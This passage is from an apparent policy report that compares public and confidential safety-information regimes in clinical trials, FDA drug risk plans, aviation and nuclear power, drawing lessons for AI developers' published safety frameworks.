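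Sponsors complied best when someone could withhold something they wanted. Since 2005, leading medical journals have required registration before enrolment as a condition of publication, according to *Results and Outcome Reporting In ClinicalTrials.gov, What Makes it Happen?*. In Zou and colleagues' study, sponsors had registered 64% of the trials that predated the 2007 Act's requirements but posted results for only 10%, and the journals' rule covered only registration. Sponsors registered and posted results for all 41 trials that were subject to the Act. These trials supported successful drug applications, and applicants must certify to the FDA that they have complied with the registry rules. A company awaiting approval has a strong reason to avoid trouble with the agency over missing paperwork, whereas a university that has finished an unsuccessful trial may want nothing from it.

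League tables have had less effect. Oxford's Bennett Institute publishes a tracker, *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?*, which ranks named sponsors and shows how many days overdue each trial is. DeVito and colleagues, who set it up, hoped that public audit would help in the absence of enforcement. But compliance stayed flat from July 2018 to September 2019, while the tracker was running. Compliance might have fallen without the tracker, but there is no sign that it produced a large gain.

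Universities Allied for Essential Medicines (UAEM), a student-led group, took a more active approach, using the tracker to contact sponsors with many overdue trials. Its *FDAAA 801 Compliance Outreach and Impact Analysis* (2026) reports that compliance among 39 sponsors rose by an average of 2.17% between December 2025 and March 2026. Some institutions improved notably after the students wrote to them, while others stagnated or got worse. The group reports no comparison with sponsors it did not contact, so some or all of the increase might have happened anyway.

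Funders could probably achieve more, but they have left much of their power unused. UAEM points out that the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, can withhold grants from researchers who fail to report. Losing grants should worry a university more than a fine it does not expect to pay. The government's own poor record in 2019 suggests that its research agencies were putting little pressure even on their own staff.

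The general threat of fines has been weak, but formal notices seem to work on the sponsors that receive them. UAEM, which has pressed the FDA for more enforcement, and Califf and colleagues, who defend the agency, agree on this. UAEM also asked the agency to publish its pre-notices, and the FDA (2024) discussed that request in its reply to the group's petition. Formal notices name the recipient, are public and set a 30-day limit, so we cannot tell from the ten cases which of these matters most.

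Many sponsors may fail to file through neglect rather than concealment. In DeVito and colleagues' analysis, the odds that the most experienced sponsors had posted a trial's results were 17 times those of the least experienced. If the least experienced posted half of their results, the most experienced would post about 94%. Large sponsors can employ staff to track deadlines, and Califf and colleagues cite interviews in which trial staff described confusion about the rules and credited central offices with successful filing. Reminders should help sponsors that forget to file, but not those that want to hide a failed drug. DeVito and colleagues found that companies were more likely than other sponsors to file on time, but that their overdue trials were more likely to stay unreported. Some of those companies may have been withholding results on purpose.

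TranspariMED expects the FDA's 2026 messages to bring in hundreds of missing results, because it has seen similar prompts work in Europe. It plans to request the list of recipients and check which of them filed. But the FDA wrote to all the sponsors on the same day, so there is no similar group without a reminder to compare them with. Sending the messages in random batches a few months apart could have helped to separate sponsors who had forgotten to file from those hiding results, because filings by sponsors still waiting for a message would have shown how many results were coming anyway.

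## Evaluations of drug risk plans

The FDA can require public safety plans, called Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategies (REMS), for risky medicines. These are the closest pharmaceutical counterpart to an AI developer's framework. The FDA must approve each plan, and if a company breaks its plan, the agency can fine it or stop it from selling the drug. REMS therefore give some idea of what published safety plans can achieve under a stronger regulator than California's.

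### Who writes a REMS and who can read it

Congress created REMS in 2007, after the painkiller Vioxx contributed to many deaths from heart attacks and strokes. In *Don't sell out safety*, an advocacy group's defence of the system, Worthy (2016) argues that REMS let patients have drugs that would otherwise be too dangerous to approve. If the alternative is no drug, a plan can be worthwhile even when some patients still come to harm.

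The FDA decides whether a drug needs a plan and what kinds of measures it must include. The manufacturer then drafts the plan and negotiates the details with the agency. The simplest plans consist of a leaflet for patients. Others add messages to doctors, such as letters about the risk. For the most dangerous drugs, the FDA can impose binding conditions, which it calls "elements to assure safe use". Doctors may need special training, pharmacies may need certification, and patients may need regular monitoring, a place on a registry, or a laboratory test before they can collect the drug. The agency can also restrict a drug to certain settings, such as hospitals.

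The FDA has largely stopped using REMS that only inform people. Of the 199 REMS it approved from 2008 to 2011, 119 relied on a leaflet, 48 on messages to doctors and 32 on binding conditions, according to *FDA Lacks Comprehensive Data to Determine Whether REMS Improve Drug Safety* (2013), by the US health department's Office of Inspector General. *Physician experiences with and perceptions of risk evaluation and mitigation strategy programs* (Sarpatwari, Brown and colleagues, 2023) notes that by May 2023, 59 of the 63 remaining REMS had binding conditions. Many drugs still come with the leaflets, which the FDA can require without a REMS.

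Binding conditions can also serve commercial ends. Generic drug makers need samples of a brand-name drug to test their copies against, and they have accused brand-name companies of using REMS restrictions as a pretext for refusing to sell them any. Worthy rejects the accusation and points out that a company could breach its own plan by supplying samples.

The FDA's website publishes REMS plans and the approval letters that list what the manufacturer should measure to find out whether the plan is working. The manufacturer must normally send the FDA an assessment after 18 months, three years and seven years, and often more frequently for the riskiest drugs. These assessments are harder to obtain than the plans, and the researchers who studied the fentanyl plan had to file a records request to get them.

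The European Union requires a risk management plan with every application to sell a new medicine, whereas in the United States Worthy counted only 12 REMS among 107 new medicines approved from 2012 to 2015. A European plan lists the drug's known and suspected risks, the gaps in what the company knows about its safety, the studies the company will run and the steps it will take to reduce the risks. The European Medicines Agency publishes summaries of the plans for medicines authorised across the Union. Huynh, Toyserkani and Morrato (2021) mention in *Pragmatic applications of implementation science frameworks to regulatory science* that the agency also issues guidance on evaluating whether the steps work. For many medicines the only steps are the ordinary label and leaflet, so a European plan often consists more of research than of controls.

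### Seven of 49 plans met all their goals

The Inspector General examined manufacturers' latest assessments of 49 plans and the FDA's reviews of those assessments. It tallied the FDA reviewers' conclusions and did not judge the plans itself.

| Main measure in the plan | Met all goals | Did not meet all goals | FDA could not tell | FDA did not say | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaflet for patients | 4 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 11 |
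| Messages to doctors | 2 | 10 | 5 | 2 | 19 |
| Binding conditions | 1 | 8 | 8 | 2 | 19 |
| All plans | 7 | 21 | 17 | 4 | 49 |

Leaflets seem to do best in this table, but they usually have the easiest goals. A leaflet meets its goal if patients understand the risk, while a plan with binding conditions may have to prevent every exposure during pregnancy. A plan can also reduce harm considerably without meeting all its goals. When reviewers found that a plan fell short, it was usually because patients or doctors did not know enough about the risk.

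In 23 of the 49 assessments, the manufacturer left out information that the FDA had asked for. The agency could not punish these omissions because the law let it enforce the plan itself but not its list of what to measure. Its reviewers recommended telling only six of the 23 companies that their assessments were incomplete. The FDA could have penalised the ten companies that sent their assessments late, but it had never taken enforcement action of this kind.

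Repeated assessments solved few problems. Of the 22 weaknesses reviewers found in earlier assessments, 19 remained in the next round.

The law also required the FDA to evaluate the binding conditions of at least one drug each year. By the end of 2011 it had done so once, for the acne drug isotretinoin, which can cause severe birth defects. Officials and industry representatives had no data on how doctors used the drug before the plan and could not separate the plan's effect from other changes. The FDA agreed with most of the Inspector General's recommendations but said measuring the impact of REMS would always be difficult.

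### What manufacturers measure

Most measures in later plans concerned how well the programme was running. *Adaptation for Regulatory Application* (Toyserkani, Huynh and Morrato, 2020) classified all 540 measures in the assessment plans for 18 drugs with binding conditions, which the FDA approved between 2014 and 2018.

| What the measure covers | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Running the programme, such as the date its website opened | 315 | 58% |
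| Delivery of materials and enrolment | 112 | 21% |
| Knowledge and safe behaviour | 72 | 13% |
| Health outcomes | 30 | 6% |
| Whether the practices last | 8 | 1% |
| Unclear | 3 | 1% |

In a count like this, a reliable registry of deaths has the same weight as the opening date of a website, so a plan with few health measures could still be informative. Health outcomes are also hard to measure when the harm is rare, and doctors under-report side effects. But the classification shows how a company could complete most of its assessment without finding out whether patients were safer. Huynh and colleagues later extended the analysis to 23 plans and 674 measures and found the same emphasis. They added that none of the measures tested the assumptions behind a programme's design, such as the assumption that doctors prescribe a drug wrongly because they do not know the rules.

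### Fast-acting fentanyl

Fentanyl is an opioid much stronger than morphine. The FDA approved fast-acting lozenges, tablets and sprays of it only for sudden pain in cancer patients who already take opioids around the clock. In patients whose bodies are not used to opioids, any dose can cause life-threatening breathing problems.

The REMS for these products began in March 2012. According to *Development of Federally Mandated Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategies (REMS)* (Pergolizzi, Gharibo and colleagues, 2013), doctors had to study the risks, pass a test and enrol. Pharmacies needed certification, and doctors and patients had to sign an agreement. By this account, an electronic system confirmed that everyone had enrolled but did not check whether the patient already took opioids, leaving that check to the doctor.

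In *Assessment of the FDA Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy* (2019), Rollman, Heyward and colleagues used a freedom of information request to find out how the plan had worked. The FDA released 3,812 pages in January 2018, and another 1,065 after the researchers appealed against its redactions. The documents included six of the manufacturers' assessments and the agency's replies.

After a year, 87% of doctors surveyed by the manufacturers knew that the drugs were unsafe for patients who were not used to opioids. But insurance records in the four-year report indicated that 12,916 of 25,322 patients, or 51%, were not used to opioids when they received the drugs. In that year's survey, 34% of doctors also said they prescribed them for long-term pain unrelated to cancer. Many doctors seem to have known the rule and broken it, so more training was unlikely to solve the problem.

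The FDA's main response was to ask for more information.

| Date | What the FDA did |
|---|---|
| After the one-year report | Softened the agreement after complaints that it restricted doctors: "My patient is opioid tolerant" became a statement that the doctor understood the definition |
| August 2014 | Asked manufacturers to track prescriptions to patients not used to opioids |
| August 2015 | Asked for an analysis of insurance records |
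| November 2016 | Asked for a more detailed analysis, having seen the 51% figure |
| December 2017 | Concluded that the plan was not meeting its overall goal, and asked for further analysis |

The plan allowed the manufacturers to suspend or expel doctors who broke the rules. They reported no expulsions and no cases of doctors prescribing to patients who were not used to opioids, even though their own data suggested there were thousands of such prescriptions. They had little commercial reason to look hard, because expelling a doctor meant losing a customer. An AI developer that has to stop customers from misusing its model faces a similar conflict. But it has more direct control over its own safety tests than drug companies had over doctors who did not work for them.

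The documents are weaker evidence on whether the plan reduced misuse. The 51% figure has no equivalent from before March 2012, so misuse could have been more common then. Insurance records also miss opioids that patients paid for themselves, and the FDA asked the manufacturers to check their method of identifying patients at risk. The surveys are even less reliable, because only about 6% of the doctors contacted took part.

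### Evidence that the fentanyl plan helped

*Association of a Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy Program With Transmucosal Fentanyl* (Fleischman, Auth and colleagues, 2019) used prescription records from 2010 to 2014 from Medicare, the federal insurance scheme for older and disabled Americans. These records covered the period before the plan began, which the manufacturers' reports did not. When the plan began, prescriptions for fast-acting fentanyl fell by 27% relative to the existing trend. Prescriptions for opioids in general did not fall at that point, so a wider change in attitudes to opioids probably does not explain the drop.

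After the fall, prescriptions began to rise by about 2% a month and were close to their earlier level by the end of 2014, according to Psychiatric News' *Study Finds REMS Program for Fentanyl Formulation Inadequate*. Fewer doctors were prescribing the drugs than before, but the remaining doctors prescribed more.

The plan seems to have had a more lasting effect on who received the drugs. Before it began, about 30% of first prescriptions went to patients with no record of opioid tolerance. That share fell by about six percentage points when the plan started and kept falling. The share of prescriptions for patients without cancer did not clearly change and was 72% over the whole period.

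These results conflict with the 51% figure less than they appear to. Fleischman and colleagues counted patients as used to opioids if their average dose was high enough over any of several periods, from a week to 90 days. The manufacturers required a high enough dose on each of the seven days immediately before the prescription. This stricter test would put more patients in the at-risk group. The two analyses also covered different patients. The plan may well have reduced dangerous prescribing among Medicare patients while leaving a great deal of it across the country.

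### Other drugs, and what doctors and patients noticed

Another REMS, for long-acting opioids such as OxyContin, required manufacturers to pay for training for doctors from 2012 but did not require doctors to take it. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University also studied this plan through a records request and found that the FDA had not adequately tracked whether the training worked, according to Mother Jones' *New Internal Documents Paint a Depressing Picture of the FDA's Response* (2019). In one review that Sarpatwari and colleagues cite, only 28% of prescribers had taken the training by 2016. They also cite a study that found fewer opioid overdoses among Medicaid patients after the plan began, but the study could not separate the plan's effect from those of other efforts at the time.

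The HHS Office of Inspector General returned to the subject in *FDA's Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategies* (2020), which described the effectiveness of both opioid plans as uncertain. The report called for compulsory training, which the FDA opposed, and for powers to punish simple violations, according to Citeline's *US FDA Needs 'More Streamlined' REMS Enforcement Authority, Inspector General Says*. Stopping sales of a drug is a severe penalty that also hurts patients who need the drug, so a regulator may hesitate to impose it over a missing survey. A federal list of the office's recommendations shows all four from the 2020 report as open.

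Results for other drugs vary. Sarpatwari and colleagues cite a study in which doctors prescribed the blood-disorder drug eltrombopag less often for unapproved uses while its REMS was in force. Another study found that a REMS for two anaemia drugs did not change how often doctors started patients on them without good evidence.

Sarpatwari and colleagues also interviewed 31 doctors who prescribed one of four drugs with demanding plans. Most understood the requirements but thought these had little effect, because they would have explained the risks and ordered the tests anyway. Some valued the extra oversight, and one who prescribed riociguat, a drug that can cause birth defects, admitted that without the monthly checks "we probably would be a little slacker". Another noted that the plan for natalizumab, a drug for multiple sclerosis and Crohn's disease, required doctors to record that they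 had completed the monitoring but did not ensure that they had done it properly. All but three of the doctors worked at academic medical centres. Several thought that the plans helped less experienced doctors more, but the study included few such doctors.

Patients knew less about the plans. *Patient and Caregiver Experiences With and Perceptions of Risk Evaluation and Mitigation* (Sarpatwari, Brown and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 63 patients and carers about the same four drugs. All of them knew they had to meet certain conditions to get the medicine, but far fewer knew that the conditions were part of a government safety programme. Twenty thought the programme existed to benefit the manufacturer or the doctor. Patients could follow a rule, such as taking a monthly pregnancy test, without knowing that a published plan required it. Thirty-four had at some point found it harder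 to get their medicine, for reasons other than insurance.

### Keeping the clozapine warning and dropping the blood test

Clozapine treats schizophrenia that has not responded to other drugs, and it can reduce suicidal behaviour. It can also severely lower certain white blood cell counts, which can lead to fatal infections. Under the drug's REMS, doctors, pharmacies and patients had to enrol, and pharmacies needed a blood test result before they could dispense it.

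The FDA stopped expecting people to take part in the clozapine risk plan on 24 February 2025, according to its *Information on Clozapine* (2025), and formally ended the plan on 13 June. In its safety notice, the FDA (2025) explained that the risk remained but that the plan was no longer necessary and might prevent patients from getting treatment. The FDA based this decision on its own re-evaluation and on a November 2024 meeting of two advisory committees. The re-evaluation included studies of how often patients had the required tests and how often they developed the blood disorder, according to PharmaNow, a trade publication.

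The FDA kept its most prominent warning on clozapine's label and still recommends the blood tests. But pharmacies can now dispense the drug without seeing a result, as the ASCP, an American society of specialists in psychiatric drugs, points out. Researchers can therefore separate the effect of informing doctors from the effect of obliging them to test. If doctors order far fewer tests under the same warning, the obligation was probably making some of them test.

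Even a large fall in testing would not show that the FDA was wrong to end the plan. Researchers would also need to count serious infections and the patients who benefited because clozapine had become easier to get. A compulsory test can prevent infections and still do more harm than good if it keeps enough people from an effective drug.

The effect of publishing a REMS is harder to isolate because the FDA publishes all of them, so researchers cannot compare public plans with secret ones. The FDA approved the fentanyl plan in December 2011, but its conditions applied only from March 2012, and Fleischman and colleagues found that prescriptions dropped then. This timing suggests that the conditions are a more likely cause than publication, although the study did not look for an earlier drop and could not separate the effects of enrolment and training.

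Warnings alone may not prevent widespread misuse. Punjabi and Ramírez (2024), in *Appropriateness of Prescribing Transmucosal Immediate-Release Fentanyl in the Emergency Room*, reviewed 140 patients at a Madrid hospital in 2019 and 2022, following a 2018 warning about unapproved uses of fast-acting fentanyl. Only 33% met the criteria for receiving the drug before they were admitted. The study has no figures from before the warning, so it cannot show whether prescribing had improved.

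Publishing the manufacturers' assessments might have achieved more than publishing the plans. The fentanyl manufacturers reported the 51% figure in December 2015, but Rollman and colleagues received the documents only in 2018. They gave their early findings to the FDA's advisers that August, and Psychiatric News reports that the agency later announced steps to strengthen the plan. The researchers' findings cannot fully explain those steps, because the FDA had already concluded in December 2017 that the plan was failing. But if the agency had published each assessment when it arrived, doctors and journalists could have pressed for changes about two years earlier.

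## Public and confidential safety information in aviation and nuclear power

The FDA published the fentanyl plan but not the assessments that showed it failing. In aviation and nuclear power, regulators and companies deliberately keep some safety information confidential. The public can look up how well a country supervises its airlines or how often an American reactor has shut down unexpectedly, but not the names of pilots who report their own mistakes or the nuclear industry's ratings of its plants. Both industries became much safer while they used publicity and secrecy together, so comparing these schemes cannot isolate the effect of either. It can still show who acted on the information and how.

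### UN audits of national aviation authorities

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, has audited governments' oversight of aviation since 1999. It does not assess individual airlines. Its auditors check whether a country has adequate aviation laws, trains its inspectors, supervises airlines after licensing them and gets safety problems fixed. ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach* defines a country's score as the percentage of applicable questions on which it satisfies the auditors. The audits from 2022 to 2024 used 790 questions. If all of them applied, a country with the global average score of about 69% would fail nearly 250.

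At a conference in Montreal in March 2006, governments disagreed about whether to publish the results. Six African countries, Panama and Cuba argued that governments should share them only with one another, because publicity could hurt their airlines and tourism. ICAO's leader, Assad Kotaite, then offered countries two years to improve before publication, and FlightGlobal (2006) reported that opponents changed sides within half an hour. The World Bank and the European Commission announced that they would help only countries that agreed to publish. Disclosure therefore came with a deadline and an offer of money, either of which could have led governments to improve.

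According to FlightGlobal, an ICAO official said in 2008 that 188 of the 190 member states had agreed to publish their audit results, but many chose to reveal very little. AeroSafety World (2008), a trade magazine, found results online for 28 countries. Fourteen had posted the full report, which averaged 152 pages. The other 14 had posted only a one-page chart that rated them from 1 to 10 on eight aspects of oversight, and another 47 countries had agreed to post only the chart. Australia, France and the United Kingdom were among the 47, although they had published a fuller report of their previous audit.

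Today ICAO's *Safety Audit Results* page lets anyone compare countries' scores. When ICAO has a significant safety concern about a country, it gives the full technical details to all its member governments, which can decide whether to act.

Among the 159 countries in ICAO's ten-year comparison, the average score rose from 62.5% in 2014 to 68.7% in 2024. The improvement was uneven.

| Aspect of oversight | 2014 | 2024 | Change (points) |
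|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation law | 73.9% | 78.3% | +4.4 |
| Operating regulations | 65.8% | 74.9% | +9.1 |
| Government organisation and functions | 60.8% | 72.6% | +11.8 |
| Qualified technical staff | 48.5% | 63.2% | +14.7 |
| Technical guidance and tools | 63.8% | 71.7% | +7.9 |
| Licensing and certification | 69.4% | 74.0% | +4.6 |
| Surveillance of licence holders | 58.6% | 63.1% | +4.5 |
| Resolution of safety problems | 55.1% | 57.1% | +2.0 |

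Scores in the first five rows, which mostly concern what a government needs to supervise aviation, rose by an average of 9.6 points. Scores in the last three, which ICAO groups as "implementation", rose by an average of only 3.7. This is roughly what one would expect if governments find it easier to pass regulations than to inspect airlines and make them fix faults. Trained inspectors are still a real improvement, so the change is more than box-ticking, and better supervision may follow later.

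ICAO also compared successive audits of the same countries. Scores rose in 50 cases, by about 21 points on average, and fell in 39, by about 15. ICAO interprets the overall gain of five points as a sign that its programme works, but countries with an unusually bad result often do better next time anyway. ICAO also considers a country's progress when it plans its visits, so improving countries may receive new scores sooner. Even if the audits caused the gain, governments may have been responding to the auditors rather than to publication.

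### Europe's list of banned airlines

The European Union (EU) publishes safety decisions that carry an immediate penalty. Since March 2006, its Air Safety List has named the airlines that the EU bans or restricts in European airspace.

The list began as a proposal to inform passengers, according to the European Commission's *Evaluation of Regulation (EC) No 2111/2005* (2019). In February 2005, a year after an Egyptian airliner crashed and killed more than 130 Europeans, the Commission proposed publishing the bans that individual countries had imposed. It also wanted companies to tell passengers which airline would actually fly them. A few weeks later, an airline that some countries had banned began landing at nearby airports in other countries and taking its passengers the rest of the way by bus. After several more fatal crashes that summer, lawmakers added a common ban to the proposal.

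The Commission considers whether an airline has serious safety faults, and whether the airline and its national authority are able and willing to fix them. The airline can defend itself at a hearing. The Commission has relied increasingly on ICAO's audits for these decisions, and many countries outside Europe also ban the listed airlines, according to AeroSafety World (2010). A country's airlines can therefore lose access to several markets after a bad audit.

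The EU Air Safety List probably works mainly because governments enforce the ban, and passengers seem to play a smaller part. In a survey that accompanied the European Commission's *Commission updates EU Air Safety List* (2026), half of Europeans knew of the list but only 12% checked it before flying. Only 8% said they would still book with a listed airline, although this is what people expect to do rather than what they have done.

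Kyrgyzstan shows that the ban can change conduct, but slowly. The Commission banned all the country's airlines in 2006 and lifted the ban in June 2026. Shortly before that, the Kyrgyz authority suspended the operating certificates of five airlines, leaving seven, as part of its effort to get off the list, according to ch-aviation's *EU lifts ban on Kyrgyz carriers, adds Air Express Algeria* (2026). Many other countries have not got off the list. *What airlines are on the EU blacklist* (Wood, 2026) reports that in July 2026 it still banned 154 airlines and identified 16 national authorities as inadequate.

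The Commission, evaluating its own policy, concluded in *Evaluations show EU aviation safety legislation on the right track* (2019) that the EU's list of banned airlines gives other countries a strong incentive to improve. It also noted that only a small share of its investigations had ended in a ban, and took this as evidence of deterrence. Some airlines probably did fix their faults to avoid a ban, but others may never have been dangerous enough to deserve one.

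### Accident reports and the secrecy behind them

International rules require the country investigating an air accident to publish a final report, within a year if possible. The investigation's purpose under these rules is to prevent accidents, not to assign blame. But American law bars the National Transportation Safety Board from releasing cockpit voice recordings, and bars people who sue for damages from using the Board's report as evidence. Lawmakers accepted these limits on openness partly so that crews and companies would cooperate with investigators.

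Public reports let other countries learn from an accident, but nobody has to follow their recommendations. AeroSafety World's 2008 article lists several recommendations that governments sent to ICAO, with ICAO's replies. After a fatal Boeing 747 crash on take-off in 2004, Canada asked for a system that would warn crews early if their aircraft was accelerating too slowly. ICAO replied that the technology first had to mature and prove effective. The Netherlands had more success when it asked ICAO, after an airliner overran a runway in 2003, to find a way to make audit results public. ICAO cited the 2006 agreement in its reply.

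Many countries still investigate accidents poorly. Accident investigation was the weakest of the eight areas that ICAO audited, with a global average score of 56% in 2024. The average was 44% in ICAO's eastern and southern African region and 64% in its European and North Atlantic region. ICAO found that many governments lacked adequate laws, staff and money for investigations, so the public record is probably thinnest in some of the places that most need it.

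### Airlines that managed the delay statistics

Flight-delay statistics show how companies can improve a published figure without improving much else. Since 1987 the American government has required large airlines to report their delays, and it ranks them by the share of flights that arrive less than 15 minutes late. An airline gains more in the ranking by speeding up a flight that would be 15 minutes late than by cutting an hour from a three-hour delay.

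Forbes, Lederman and Tombe (2015), in *Quality Disclosure Programs and Internal Organizational Practices*, found that airlines responded very differently to the incentive to keep flights less than 15 minutes late. They used each flight's landing time to estimate how late it would reach the gate. In an example from the American Economic Association's *How do firms respond to quality disclosure requirements?* (2015), a flight that lands nine minutes after its scheduled arrival time and normally needs six minutes to reach the gate should be 15 minutes late, but it counts as on time if ground staff save one minute. Flights predicted to be 15 minutes late were significantly more likely than others to reach the gate exactly one minute sooner than predicted.

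An earlier draft, *Quality Disclosure and Gaming* (2011), reports that five airlines promised every employee a monthly bonus if the airline ranked high enough.

| Airline | Bonus began | Rank needed at first | Months with a bonus in the first year | Evidence of gaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continental | 1995 | Top five | 10 | Yes |
| TWA | 1996 | Top five | 4 | Yes |
| American | 2003 | First or second | 0 | No |
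| US Airways | 2005 | First | 0 | No |
| United | 2009 | First or second | 1 | No |

At Continental, flights that would have been 15 to 16 minutes late took about 13% less time to reach the gate than flights with short expected delays. The effect at TWA was similar. Part of the reduction was real, and part came from staff misreporting arrival times. The economists found no gaming at airlines without a bonus. Executives' concern about the ranking was apparently not enough without an incentive for the staff who could save a minute.

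These statistics measure punctuality, not safety, but a published safety measure with a sharp threshold could create the same incentive. Airlines also choose their own timetables. *Quality disclosure when firms set their own quality targets* (Forbes, Lederman and Wither, 2019) points out that an airline can improve its record by scheduling more time for the same flight. Similarly, a company that writes its own safety plan can make it easier to meet by promising little.

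### Confidential reports from crews

In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board, after the crew misunderstood an instruction about when to descend. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a scheme to collect such reports in 1975. It soon asked the space agency NASA to run it, because pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the body that could suspend their licences. The Aviation Safety Reporting System has worked in much the same way since 1976:

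1. A pilot, air traffic controller, mechanic or cabin crew member sends NASA a report of something that went wrong.
2. NASA's analysts read it, contact the person if they need more detail, and warn the FAA or others about urgent hazards.
3. They remove names and other identifying details, and return the part of the form that identifies the reporter.
4. They add many of the reports to a database that anyone can search.

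The FAA may not use these reports to punish the people who file them, unless the reports concern an accident or a crime. If it learns of a violation from another source, it can still record the violation but will not fine the pilot or suspend their licence, provided that the pilot reported it to NASA within ten days, it was unintentional, and the pilot had not committed another violation in the previous five years.

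If a pilot drifts from the assigned altitude and then corrects the error, reporting it under an ordinary disclosure duty can only get the pilot into trouble. Under the NASA scheme, reporting takes a few minutes and protects the pilot if a controller noticed the error. But the incentive to report is strongest for mistakes that someone else may have seen, so the reports are not a representative sample. Analysts can use them to identify hazards, but not to estimate how common those hazards are.

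Denmark provides some of the clearest evidence that such protection makes people more candid. In 2001 it changed the law so that air traffic controllers could report their mistakes confidentially and without punishment. They filed more than 900 reports in the first year, up from about 15 the year before. Controllers are very unlikely to have made 60 times as many mistakes, so nearly all of the rise must have come from more honest reporting. But the law also penalised controllers who failed to report, so confidentiality and immunity alone cannot explain the increase.

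American airlines run two further voluntary programmes. In the first, employees report safety problems to a committee with members from the airline, the FAA and usually the union. If the committee accepts a report, the FAA does not punish the employee. The programme excludes crimes and deliberate violations. In the second, software searches data recorded on ordinary flights for events such as overly fast approaches, and the airline looks for patterns across many flights. The FAA has agreed not to use these data for punishment except in cases of criminal or deliberate conduct. This programme does not depend on anyone admitting a mistake, but pilots' unions would probably resist it if managers used the data to discipline crews.

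NASA's scheme keeps confidential who made a mistake, but it publishes what happened. By contrast, SB 53's exemption for AI incident reports can keep both the content of a report and its source from the public.

### Safety management systems and Boeing's plan

An airline's safety management system is the closest equivalent in aviation to an AI developer's framework. American rules require it to have four parts:

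- **Safety policy:** The company sets safety objectives, makes a senior executive accountable for them and states how employees should report hazards.
- **Risk management:** Staff identify hazards, judge how likely and how severe the harm would be, and decide how to control it.
- **Safety assurance:** The company checks whether those controls work, using audits, operating data and a confidential reporting system for employees.
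- **Safety promotion:** The company trains its staff and tells them what it has learned.

Large American airlines have had to meet these requirements since 2018, and in 2024 the FAA extended them to charter airlines and the main aircraft manufacturers. Companies must keep records and show them to the FAA, but they do not have to publish the system. Aviation's safety record therefore suggests, if anything, that a plan can be useful when only employees and a regulator read it, and is not evidence that publishing safety plans works.

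After a panel blew out of a Boeing 737 MAX in flight in January 2024, the FAA gave the company 90 days to explain how it would fix its quality problems. Boeing submitted a plan that May but published only a summary, in which it promised better training, simpler work instructions, fewer defects and a stronger safety culture. The summary also listed six measures that Boeing would monitor, including employees' proficiency, parts shortages, hours spent redoing work and jobs left unfinished when an aircraft leaves final assembly.

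These measures are more specific than a general promise to put safety first. But the summary did not give Boeing's results or the levels that would trigger action, so readers could not use it to tell whether quality was improving. The FAA had the full plan and could enforce it through its limit on how many 737 MAX aircraft Boeing could build each month. If Boeing's quality has improved since then, this limit is a more likely cause than the published summary.

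### Peer reviews at American nuclear plants

A stuck valve helped cause the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which partly melted a reactor core. Similar valves had failed eleven times before, but companies had not shared this experience across the industry, according to *Lessons Learned from "Lessons Learned"* (Blandford and May, 2012). The industry responded by creating the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a private, member-funded body. INPO now has about 300 staff and another 60 on loan from companies, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth*.

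About every two years, experts from INPO and other power companies visit each American reactor. They judge how well people run the plant, not just whether it meets the legal minimum, and the company's chief executive receives the results in person, as World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture* describes. Once a year, INPO also shows the chief executives a ranking of plants in a closed session, according to Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power*.

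*Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994) calls this "communitarian regulation" and describes its success as surprising. The title refers to the companies' shared fate. After Three Mile Island, executives knew that another accident anywhere could turn the public and the government against every plant, so each company had a reason to care how the others behaved. One utility executive, quoted in Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010), said the industry knows "we sink or swim together". Executives who would dismiss an outside critic also found it harder to ignore colleagues who ran the same kind of plant and knew good practice.

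Blandford and May argue that reviewers and operators would not criticise frankly if the public could read their comments. But insurers use INPO's ratings to set premiums, and investors use them to assess power companies, so a bad rating can cost a company money even though the public never sees it. INPO's pressure has also led to plant shutdowns and changes of leadership, according to a presentation published by CSIS (2011), although some members resisted its authority in the first five years.

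Peer pressure has also depended on the public regulator. In 1987 the NRC closed the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that operators had slept on duty. INPO had privately criticised the plant's management for years, but the company's top executives left only after the shutdown. Blandford and May consider INPO's international counterpart, the World Association of Nuclear Operators, less effective because it has little real authority and no effective financial incentives. It mostly shares information, so confidentiality alone does not seem to be enough.

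Peer review also did not prevent one of the industry's worst failures. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that corrosion had eaten a roughly football-sized hole in the reactor vessel's lid, leaving only a thin steel lining in places. Blandford and May blame the operator, the NRC and INPO, and note that prosecutors charged two former employees and a contractor over a cover-up. Dishonest managers can still hide a fault from a confidential review, even though confidentiality gives honest ones a reason to speak freely.

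AI companies would find it hard to copy INPO. James Ellis, who used to run it, attributed its success partly to conditions that other industries lack. Nuclear companies had all been through the same defining accident, used nearly identical technology, served separate regions and had few trade secrets to protect. AI developers compete directly for customers and guard their methods, though they might still all fear that one company's disaster would bring them strict regulation.

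### Public ratings of the same plants

The NRC publishes its own assessments of the plants that INPO reviews in private. In the 1990s it gave each plant a numerical rating with supporting information, according to the FAA's *Aviation Safety Data Accessibility Study Index*. Since 2000 it has used colours, from green through white and yellow to red, to rate performance indicators and the faults its inspectors find. For example, a plant is rated white if it has more than three unplanned shutdowns per 7,000 hours of operation (about ten months), and the NRC then inspects it more closely.

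Unlike safety plans, these ratings report results that readers can compare. They also have consequences, because extra inspections take up a company's time and money. But an indicator that counts shutdowns could make operators hesitate to shut down a reactor when they should, which would be a more dangerous form of gaming than hurrying an aircraft to its gate.

American reactors became safer under this combination of public and confidential information. According to the NRC's *Fact Sheet on Plant Safety Performance After the TMI-2 Accident*, the number of significant safety events fell from almost 2.5 per plant in 1985 to 0.1 in 2007. Automatic shutdowns across the industry fell from over 500 to about 50. The NRC lists publishing performance information among the changes since the accident, along with resident inspectors, immediate reporting of serious events and more attention to human error.

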